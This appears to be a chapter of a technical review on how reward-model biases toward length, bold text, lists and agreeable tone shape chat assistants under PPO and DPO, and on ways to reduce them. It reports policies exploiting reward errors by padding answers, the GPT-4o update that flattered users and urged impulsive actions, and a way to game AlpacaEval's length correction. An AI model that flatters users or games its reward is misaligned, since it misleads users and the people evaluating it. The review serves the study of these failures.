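A separate experiment offers better evidence of robustness. Go and colleagues used existing DeBERTa reward models as stand-ins for human judges, trained new reward models on their choices, and then used the new models to pick the best answer from larger and larger samples. They checked whether the new model's average score rose together with the stand-in's. For the model built on features scored by Flan-T5-XL, the rank correlation was 0.93 on both HH-RLHF and SHP. For the standard reward model, it was 0.67 on HH-RLHF and only 0.06 on SHP, where choosing from more answers raised the standard score with almost no consistent effect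 on the stand-in's score. The models with hand-engineered features were clearly harder to over-optimise. But if the stand-in on HH-RLHF gives padded answers higher scores, a model that follows it closely will too.

### What the weights show

A developer can at least inspect the fitted coefficients. These are seven of the 14 from HH-RLHF, renamed so that a higher score is always the better one where the feature has a good end:

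| Feature | Weight, GPT-3.5 scores | Weight, Flan-T5-XL scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Takes context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Length in tokens | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |

All features are on a common scale, so their weights can be compared. With GPT-3.5's scores, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, and otherwise equal, has a 52.5% chance of winning. This direct reward for length is small, but the chance rises to 58.3% if the longer answer also scores one standard deviation higher on "enough detail". The scale for that feature runs from "too little detail" to "very detailed", with no point for too much detail. The feature meant to restrain length, "not too long", has almost no weight in that model.

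Readability has a negative weight when Flan-T5-XL scores the answers and a positive weight when the other language model does, although people's preferences presumably didn't depend on which model did the scoring. Most of the features correlate positively with one another, so the regression can shift weight between them with little effect on its predictions. A coefficient is easy to read, but its meaning depends on which other features are included and which language model supplied the scores.

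Individual scores can be more informative than the weights. GPT-3.5 gave the same score for detail to two answers about the Mona Lisa. One correctly attributed the painting to Leonardo da Vinci, while the other credited a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. The factuality scores were 1.69 for the first and 0.28 for the second, where zero is the average over the training data. GPT-3.5 ranked the answers correctly but scored the false one above average for factuality. A developer could see that error in the separate scores, but not in the output of a standard reward model, which would have returned a single total for each answer.

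### How length gets in through another feature

A hypothetical example shows why leaving length off the list of features isn't enough. Suppose a language model gives each answer a score D for detail. Let q be the answer's true quality and L its length, with all three variables having mean 0 and variance 1. D has a correlation of 0.6 with both q and L, while q and L are uncorrelated.

A reward that uses only D has no coefficient for length, but its correlation with length is 0.6. If the quantities are normally distributed, the answer this reward scores highest out of 16 will be about 1.06 standard deviations above average in both quality and length.

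Now subtract the part of D that length predicts:

r = D − 0.6·L.

The covariance of r with length is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The variance of r is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so its standard deviation is 0.8 and its correlation with quality is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is now 1.32 standard deviations above average in quality and average in length. In this example, giving length a negative weight works better than leaving it out.

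A regression would give the same correction if the labels depended only on quality. The best linear prediction of q is 0.94·D − 0.56·L, which has the same ratio of weights. Deleting the length term after the fit, as Chatbot Arena's style control does for its rankings, would leave 0.94·D and restore the full correlation with length.

The subtraction removes useful information when better answers really are longer. If quality and length had a correlation of 0.3, subtracting 0.6·L would lower the reward's correlation with quality from 0.6 to about 0.53. The correction breaks even when quality and length have a correlation of 0.2. Above that, it removes more useful information than noise, at least until a policy pads its answers and weakens the link between length and quality.

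### Two dozen features against 52 billion parameters

The regression in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* seems to suggest that compositional models of this kind are not a poor substitute for a large network, which they might be if human preferences depended on many subtle properties. It used 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, coded GPT-4's comparisons on the 24 features as +1, −1 or 0, and included a prior that pulled small effects towards zero.

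It predicted the human choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, had reached about 72%. The held-out set contained 1,000 pairs, so the standard error is about 1.4 points and the two accuracies are statistically indistinguishable.

The features that Movva and colleagues extracted automatically fell further short of a fine-tuned reward model. The most likely explanation is the content of the features. The list of 24 includes "truthful", "relevant", "informative" and "logically sound", and to mark a response as more truthful, GPT-4 has to process both responses and use information learned in training. The regression has few coefficients, but a very large network produces its inputs. The "helpfulness" score also came from a neural network, the smaller Flan-T5-XL.

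When two responses differed on only one feature, that difference moved a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences consistently had one of the strongest effects. In some reruns, which left out part of the data or one feature, an authoritative tone had an even stronger effect. The question given to GPT-4 described authoritative responses as confident or forceful and possibly lacking nuance, so the coefficient for this feature measures tone bias in the labels almost directly.

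Truthfulness also raised the chance of winning, but the combined effects of other features could outweigh it. If truthfulness, agreement and authority each had the maximum effect (0.24 in log-odds), a more truthful response would win only 44% of the time against one that was both more agreeable and more authoritative.

The list did not include length itself, but it did include "concise", defined in terms of avoiding unnecessary words, and "rigorous", which the prompt described as thorough and exhaustive. A preference for long answers could therefore appear under "rigorous" or "informative", as it did under "detail" in the example above, and nobody could identify it from the coefficients.

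### Adding features to a network that already reads the text

*Preference learning in shades of gray* kept the learned representation and added four hand-engineered features to it: the response's length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal and the similarity between prompt and response. The score is

r = w·h(x, y) + φ·f(x, y) + interaction terms,

where f holds the four features and the interaction terms let their effect depend on the text. The study tried this with ten language models on HH-RLHF. In the best case, a DeBERTa reward model, the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84 and the share of pairs ranked correctly from 72% to 83%.

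| Inputs to the DeBERTa model | AUC | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

These gains are hard to reconcile with the study's own description of the data. Preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The refusal rate was between 72% and 73% for both, which is so high that the indicator must be flagging many responses that aren't refusals. The distributions of similarity were almost identical. The study attributes the gains to combinations of features that have little effect alone, which is possible in principle. For example, whether a refusal is good depends on whether the request is dangerous. But the network already receives both the request and the refusal as input,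 so it is unclear what the indicator adds.

An accuracy of 83% also looks too high for this DeBERTa model, which has about 435 million parameters. The 52-billion-parameter reward model reached about 72% on the helpfulness part of this dataset. The full dataset also includes harmlessness comparisons, which may be easier, but those would help the text-only version too, and it reached only 72%. All ten models improved by a similar amount, 0.07 to 0.10 in AUC, although they ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters and some had no prior training as reward models.

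The study reports no error ranges and has no control condition. An obvious control would be to shuffle the four features among the responses and retrain. If the gain survived, it would have to come from the additional weights or a fault in the procedure rather than the features. Until someone runs such a check, the result is weak support for hybrid designs.

Even a real gain in accuracy would be weak evidence about how the model treats surface style. Length helped this model predict labels from the same source as its training data, but a model with a length bias would show the same result. The study didn't test padded answers or train a policy on the scores, and it warns that features with weak individual effects can amplify bias when combined.

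### Putting names to learned features

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to inspect features that a network has learned. Movva and colleagues used them to describe preference data, and Zhang, Shi and colleagues (*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, 2025) built one into a reward model called SARM.

They first trained the autoencoder on the internal vectors from the middle layer of Llama 3, using 50 million text sequences. They then discarded the upper half of the language model, froze the autoencoder's encoder and trained the rest on preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The score is again a weighted sum,

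r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … ,

where each z is the strength of one feature. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, there are about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

GPT-4o described each feature from texts that activate it. It described feature 58353, which has a small positive weight, as technical and analytical content such as calculations and programming. Two of the three sample texts that the researchers print for this feature end with a boxed final answer, the standard format in mathematics datasets. The description doesn't establish whether the feature responds to mathematical reasoning, to the box, or to both. Testing a counterfactual pair with and without the box could settle this.

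Once a developer knows what a feature in SARM does, they can easily intervene by changing its weight, which doesn't affect the scores of responses in which the feature is inactive. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety features, scores changed substantially on the targeted dataset and little elsewhere. If a single feature tracked bulleted lists, setting its weight to zero would remove the direct reward for lists. But if the network represents length through hundreds of features, some of which also track content, the developer has no single weight to change and faces the problem from the "detail" example on a larger scale.

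SARM would be a good subject for such a search because it was trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that four reward models trained on the same version scored verbose and jargon-heavy responses too highly.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) selected features automatically from existing autoencoders. They counted how often each feature was active in preferred and in rejected responses, then kept the 128 features with the largest difference in each direction. A small network turns a response's 256 feature values into a score, while the underlying language model stays unchanged. With about 1,000 labelled examples per task, SparseRM was more accurate than all the competing reward models on a truthfulness dataset and most of them on two safety datasets.

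However, the selection rule can pick features that track style. If preferred answers are usually longer, a feature that is active in long answers will pass the test even if nobody cared about length. The method therefore needs either preference data in which style doesn't distinguish preferred from rejected answers, or a person to review the 256 selected features and remove suspicious ones. Liu and colleagues chose tasks where truth or safety determined the label, which suits the method better than general chat would. The final network also has a hidden layer, so no single weight shows how a feature affects the score, even if the feature has a clear name.

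### Checklists written for each prompt

Developers can also write new features for each prompt. In a rubric-based reward, a person or a language model writes a checklist for a question, another language model marks which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the weighted total. For a question about a painkiller, one item might be that the answer gives the maximum daily dose. It is hard to satisfy that item by padding the answer, though padding could well raise a general score for detail. Items such as "is thorough" or "explains clearly" make the reward easier to raise by padding again.

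The marker is still a prompted language model, and in the tests described earlier, some of these judges favoured filler or flattery when choosing between whole answers. The bias should be smaller when checking for one stated fact, because the task is narrower, but it may not disappear.

Small marking errors can add up over a checklist. Suppose two answers each satisfy six of ten items. If the marker wrongly credits 10% of the missing items to a short answer and 20% to a long one that touches on the right subjects, their expected scores are 6.4 and 6.8, so the long answer scores 0.4 points higher without meeting any more items. A checklist that only awards points also gives an answer that names every possible diagnosis the point for naming the right one. Items that deduct points for unsupported claims would counter this.

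Rubrics make style bias easier to measure because they can include factual items, such as whether an answer states the maximum dose. A developer can take an answer that omits the dose, pad it, reformat it or make it sound more confident, then have the marker check the same item again. If the dose is still missing but the mark changes from unmet to met, the marker has made an error. This test doesn't require deciding how long a good answer should be.

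## What a biased reward model does to a chat assistant in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can turn a small difference in score into a large change in how an assistant writes. The size of the change depends on how much a property such as length affects the score, how much that property varies among the policy's answers, and how closely the KL penalty holds the policy to its starting point.

### From a small preference to a habit

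If a reward model's score rises by c points for every extra token, PPO gradually makes the assistant's answers longer. In each batch, some answers are longer than others by chance, the longer ones score slightly higher, and the update makes answers like them slightly more probable. Answers in the next batch are a little longer on average, and the process repeats. Lengthening stops when the gain in score no longer exceeds the rise in the KL penalty.

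The ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), shows where that point lies. If the starting lengths are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the rest of the score is unrelated to length, the new lengths have the same spread and a higher mean:

new mean length = old mean length + c·s²/β.

Suppose answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation s of 40, and the reward model adds c = 0.002 points per extra token. If two answers are otherwise equal but one is 50 tokens longer, the longer one scores 0.1 points higher, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a 52.5% chance of winning. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.04 raises the mean length by 80 tokens to 180, a length that only about one in 44 of the original answers reached. If c is negative, as in newer reward models that penalise verbosity, fine-tuning shortens answers.

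The formula also holds for any other property that varies independently of the rest, so the property's shift is its weight times its variance, divided by β. Suppose the score weights quality four times as heavily as length, but the standard deviation of length across the policy's answers to a given prompt is three times that of quality. Length then shifts 9/4 times as far as quality. On a hard question, a policy's answers can easily differ in length or layout even though all of them may be wrong.

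The calculation assumes that the score keeps rising at the same rate however long the answers get. Human ratings didn't keep rising that way in Hosking's experiments, but a reward model has few judgements of extremely long answers to learn this from.

### What PPO did to three Llama-7B policies

Singhal and colleagues ran PPO at β = 0.04 on a fine-tuned Llama-7B policy for each of their three datasets, using the reward models described earlier. They compared answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset before and after training.

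| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rise in mean score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise in score at similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise independent of length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

For the last two rows, they grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands. Within each band, they subtracted the starting model's mean score from the trained policy's. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

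In an invented example with two length bands, the starting model's short answers score 0 on average and its long ones score 1. PPO adds 0.1 to both averages and raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, so the mean score rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Of that 0.7 gain, 0.1 comes from higher scores at similar length and 0.6 comes from writing more long answers.

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from this shift towards longer answers. The extra text may still be useful, because the calculation credits length with any useful content found only in longer answers. The WebGPT and Stack policies also wrote few answers in the same length bands as their starting models, so those comparisons use little data. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with β = 0.12, which keeps the policies closer to their starting models. The share of the gain independent of length was then 15.1%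 on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is evidently imprecise, but length accounts for most of that dataset's gain in both analyses.

Without a length limit, the policies' answers would probably have been longer than the table shows. Singhal and colleagues stopped every test answer at 256 tokens, so an average of 257 on Stack means that practically all answers reached the limit. The Stack policy had little room to grow, which may be one reason more of its gain came from other features. On WebGPT, the limit during training was only 156 tokens, yet the test answers averaged 230. The policy may have learned to keep writing until it was cut off, since a truncated answer could still score well.

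One WebGPT question asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The starting model answered with a single sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the policy began with much the same point, then added discomfort, fear of injury, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. The longer answer is less clear about the cause. In another example, PPO made the answer both longer and correct. The starting model chose the wrong option in a quiz question about magnets, while the trained policy chose the right one and explained at length why the others were wrong.

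### Training on length alone

If the learned reward mostly paid for length, a reward that measures nothing else should produce a similar policy. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer is exactly L tokens long. They set L to 156 on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. For comparison, they also ran this reward without a KL penalty, and they tried drawing eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest.

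The judge was AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators made by prompting OpenAI's models. Each cell gives the mean answer length in tokens and how often the judge preferred the answers over the starting model's.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO on length alone | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| PPO on length alone, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
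| Longest of eight answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

With 500 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 2 percentage points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable on every dataset.

A judge that favours long answers could produce this result by itself, and Singhal and colleagues warn that their judge may have done so. That explanation fits Stack, where keeping the longest of eight answers did about as well as training. It doesn't fit the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. PPO on length alone won 56% with only 118 tokens, so it must have changed something besides length.

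Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy has to lengthen its answers with text that the starting model might have produced, such as further description. Without the penalty, win rates on WebGPT and RLCD did fall towards 50%, although the answers were much longer.

The experiment therefore shows only that this judge could detect no advantage from training with PPO on these learned rewards instead of a length target. People who checked the facts might have found one. In Hosking's experiments, crowdworkers missed most factual errors, and a simulated judge that missed such errors would also overlook an improvement in accuracy.

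The length reward also contained some human judgement, because the researchers chose targets to allow longer answers but not overly long ones. The learned reward had no such limit. On WebGPT, it produced answers nearly twice as long as the length reward did, but the difference in win rate was well within the margin of error.

### Reward model or optimiser?

Earlier work had largely treated longer answers as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues provide some evidence about the cause by changing one part of the training setup at a time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar uncertainty about whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or their interaction increases flattery.

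Their harmlessness reward model, which tended to score short answers higher, is the simplest check. PPO against it did not lengthen answers, so PPO doesn't do so regardless of the reward. (The answers did eventually start to look strange, so this reward had shortcuts of its own.)

Further experiments changed either PPO or the reward model while keeping the other fixed. The win rates below are against standard PPO instead of the starting model.

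| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO: KL penalty three times as strong | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| PPO: scores rescaled by their running mean and spread | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Reward model: length-balanced pairs | not reported | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Reward model: random pairing added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

None of the changes to PPO kept answers as short as the starting model's. Subtracting a length penalty from the score usually stopped the reward from improving. But PPO with the reward model trained on length-balanced Stack pairs produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with the starting model's 203, and the judge preferred them to standard PPO's. These results suggest that the reward model is the main cause of the longer answers.

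The optimiser still affects the size of the change, as the formula suggests. On WebGPT, tripling β cut the increase in length from 130 tokens to 20. Rescaling the scores removed about 100 tokens with no detectable drop in preference, so those tokens apparently did not make the judge favour the policy's answers.

On RLCD, by contrast, tripling β made no real difference to length, and random pairing produced longer answers than standard PPO even though it had weakened the reward model's correlation with length. A developer can't rely on that correlation to predict how long the final assistant's answers will be, because it is measured on ordinary answers and a policy in training soon writes answers unlike those.

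### Bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues measured formatting under best-of-n, DPO and PPO, using reward models they had intentionally biased. For best-of-n, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote the candidate answers, and the reward model trained on both kinds of biased pair picked one. As n grew, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

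These increases are modest. If each candidate independently had a 57.1% chance of containing a list, at least one of four candidates would contain one 97% of the time, and a reward model that scored responses only on whether they had lists would nearly always select a response with one. Either this reward model's scores depended mostly on other features, or the prompt largely determined the format, so the candidates seldom differed in whether they had a list. Best-of-n is also limited to responses the policy already generates.

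For DPO, the policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a preference pair. Even a tiny difference in score could therefore produce a label. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers before training began. In the iterative version, training ran in three rounds, each using new answers from the latest policy.

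The starting model was a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning and rarely used bold text. The last two rows show models that other groups trained from the same starting point, using reward models whose training data had no deliberately added biased pairs.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Grade-school maths | Coding |
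|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 64.0% |
| Iterative DPO by RLHFlow | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% | 64.0% |
| PPO by OpenRLHF | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% | 67.7% |

Researchers biased a reward model toward bold text, and iterative DPO then raised the share of answers containing bold text from about one in 270 to more than one in four. The RLHFlow model used bold text even more often, so ordinary preference data can evidently have the same effect.

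Iterative DPO and PPO increased bold text much more than offline DPO did, although Zhang and colleagues gave the offline and iterative versions the same number of reward-model queries. The first iterative round used a third of the prompts but produced about as much formatting as the whole offline run. When almost no answers contain bold text, the policy has almost no pairs from which it can learn to use it. The first round makes bold text more common, so the second round has many more such pairs.

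Zhang and colleagues also moved the reference point for the KL penalty to the latest policy after each round, which weakens the penalty. If bold text adds 0.15 points to the score, β is 0.1 and each round reaches its ideal policy, one round multiplies the odds of bold text by e^1.5, or about 4.5, and raises its share from 0.37% to 1.6%. Three rounds with a moving reference multiply the odds by about 90 and raise the share to 25%. With a fixed reference, the share would stay at 1.6% after the first round.

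### How DPO lengthens answers without a reward model

In Zhang's experiments, a reward model labelled the pairs for DPO. But DPO can also train directly on human labels, and it still lengthens answers. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO raised the mean length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. PPO raised it more on all three datasets.

In the most detailed study of this, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on HH-RLHF and on a set of Reddit summaries. Preferred answers were barely longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH-RLHF and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the policy's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β, which lets the policy move further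 from its starting point, gave longer answers.

A policy trained with DPO on fixed pairs never receives a score for its own answers, yet those answers can go far beyond the training pairs. DPO's implicit reward applies to any text, including text unlike those pairs. Park and colleagues found that this reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but that length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers from the trained policies. They conclude that the policy exploits errors in the implicit reward outside the training data, much as PPO exploits errors in a separate reward model.

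However, part of that correlation comes from how the implicit reward is calculated. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's, summed over tokens. When the policy wrote the answer, each token adds a positive amount on average, because a KL divergence can't be negative. A longer answer therefore tends to get a higher implicit reward even if the policy does not favor longer answers, so the doubling in length is better evidence of exploitation than the correlation is.

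Park and colleagues then added a term for length inside the DPO loss, which becomes

loss = −log σ(d + α·(|winner| − |loser|)),

where d is the usual difference in implicit reward, |winner| and |loser| are the lengths in tokens, and α sets the strength of the correction. When the winner is longer, the added term already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair changes the policy less. When the winner is shorter, the pair changes it more. In the ideal policy, this replaces a gain of c points per token with c − α, so an α larger than c would make answers too short.

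With this correction, answers stayed much closer to the starting model's length. At the same β, GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the corrected policy about as often as the ordinary one. Among policies whose answers had similar average lengths, the corrected one's win rate was almost 20% higher on HH-RLHF and almost 15% higher on the summaries. GPT-4 is known to favor long answers, so its judgments would tend to understate the benefit of shortening them.

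On HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass over the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, and further training increased only the length and the KL divergence from the starting model. The corrected run improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues think that ordinary DPO learns length quickly and then fails to learn subtler qualities. This fits the earlier gradient calculation, in which a frequent cue gains weight before rarer ones. However, Park and colleagues trained only one size of model on two small datasets.

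DPO may also be sensitive to length because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms to each update. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that the method is length-sensitive. Its correction made answers 10% to 40% shorter while improving performance, especially in reasoning.

### When the evaluator shares the bias

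Developers often can't see the damage in their benchmark results, because the judge favors the same surface features as the reward model. AlpacaEval, for example, gives a model 805 instructions and uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo to compare each answer with one from a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The original developers did not correct for length because they had found similar biases in people. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models could raise their win rates by exploiting those biases far more than ordinary answers do.

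*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much win rates changed when the prompt asked for concise or detailed answers. Compared with its own ordinary answers, the baseline model won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The request for detail alone raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%.

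To estimate the win rate at equal length, they fit, for each evaluated model m and baseline b,

log-odds that m wins = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x.

The first term is the general difference in strength between the models. In the second, Δ is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so extra text counts for less once an answer is much longer. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline. The second term is then set to zero, and the predicted win rate is averaged over all the instructions. Unlike the style control on Chatbot Arena, this regression estimates a separate effect of length, φ, for each model.

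After the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the verbose one. Some of the remaining gap may be fair, since a model asked to be concise can leave out useful content.

The rankings also changed. Snorkel's Mistral model, trained with DPO and using best-of-16, fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, rose 20 places as its win rate increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. Dubois and colleagues found that the largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, as one would expect if developers had been optimising for what the judge scored highly.

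The corrected ranking has a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's across 38 models, up from 0.94 before the correction, although the p-value for the improvement was 0.07. Arena's voters have stylistic preferences too, so agreement with them is limited evidence that a benchmark measures quality.

Developers could also exploit the correction. Suppose someone cuts most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaves intact only the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The model then loses when its answers are short and wins when the lengths match, so the regression predicts a high win rate at equal length. Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, and the corrected rate was 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

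Correcting for length also doesn't adjust for formatting. In Zhang's tests on answers identical except for their format, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. This casts some doubt on the AlpacaEval gains in the table above. Iterative DPO more than tripled the length-controlled win rate while greatly increasing the use of bold text and lists, but maths scores improved by less than 4 points and coding scores not at all. The policy may have become better at following instructions in ways that maths and coding tests don't measure, but we can't tell from the win rate how much of the gain came from formatting.

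### Flattery in GPT-4o

The best-known case involving tone is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, encourage their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared that week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says the update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour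 agreeable answers. Users' stored memories also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so this was not a failure of pairwise comparisons, and OpenAI doesn't blame them. In its account, OpenAI mentions side-by-side comparisons only as one of the measures in tests with users. The mechanism is still similar to the one described above, because training optimised a signal that partly measured whether users felt pleased.

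Adding a signal to the reward can reverse the direction of training. In an invented example, the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery changes the total by −0.27 + 0.05 = −0.22, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.18 + 0.20 = +0.02, so training encourages it. The advantage is tiny, but the policy can act on it in every conversation.

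The evaluation failed in much the same way as uncorrected AlpacaEval. The company's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company did not test specifically for sycophancy before launch and gave more weight to the users' positive response. Users' approval was part of both the training and the test, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to seek approval.

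OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it removed one change at a time, so the relative importance of the thumbs signal, the memory changes and the other changes is uncertain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a more direct safeguard against this drift. It changes training so that the policy can't agree with users' stances more than it did before training, but otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced.

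### How much chat training still depends on pairwise rewards

Park and colleagues found that nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in early 2024 used DPO, which trains a model on preference pairs.

According to the GPT-4o posts, in spring 2025 OpenAI followed supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using reward signals from a broader mixture of sources. In choosing the signals, it considered whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The posts add that the choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves. They don't give the weights or say whether the primary signal came from a reward model trained on pairs. If it came from such a model, the pairwise reward was restraining flattery in this case.

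To address tone, the company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and planned to let users choose among several default personalities. Offering a choice would help because people disagree about how warm or blunt an assistant should be, and better reward modelling can't solve that by itself. The posts don't discuss controls on length or formatting.

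## Reducing the bias while the reward model is trained

Developers can reduce a known bias by changing the preference pairs, the structure of the score or the loss. Each approach requires them to specify in advance which property to correct for, such as length. Each can also create the opposite bias if it ignores that the property is sometimes a sign of a better answer.

### Changing the preference pairs

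Zhang and colleagues found that deleting the pairs that show a bias does not fully remove it. Their reward model trained without any bold text or lists still slightly favored bold text. When they used it to label pairs for DPO training of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the trained model used more bold text and lists than the original. Deletion and length balancing also both discard a large part of the data, and with it much of what the reward model could have learned about quality.

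Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs instead. They searched the Skywork data for pairs in which neither answer had a given property, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. Each new pair contained the original preferred answer and the rewritten answer, which was labelled as worse. They then fine-tuned the four reward models from their audit on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per property. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in 250 examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data close to normal conversation.

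Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with most annotators, fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average over the five properties. The average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the changes for each property in percentage points.

| Property | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
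|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

All of the average improvement in miscalibration comes from vagueness and jargon, since the changes for the other three biases add up to a slight increase. The rate at which the models preferred the longer answer fell from 60% to about 45%, closer to the annotators' 34%. But the models' preferences still differed from the annotators' on almost as many individual pairs as before, so the models had become little better at identifying which long answers people disliked.

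Training overcorrected the reward models' preference for lists. The models had already picked the list version about as often as people did, but the list was labelled as worse in every added pair, so training pushed their preference below people's. The same happened with sycophancy, which the models had already chosen slightly less often than people did. Developers who use this method should therefore measure what people prefer before deciding which properties to penalise. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on several properties at once, they combined only length, jargon and vagueness. The models' preferences on all three moved closer to people's, and accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%.

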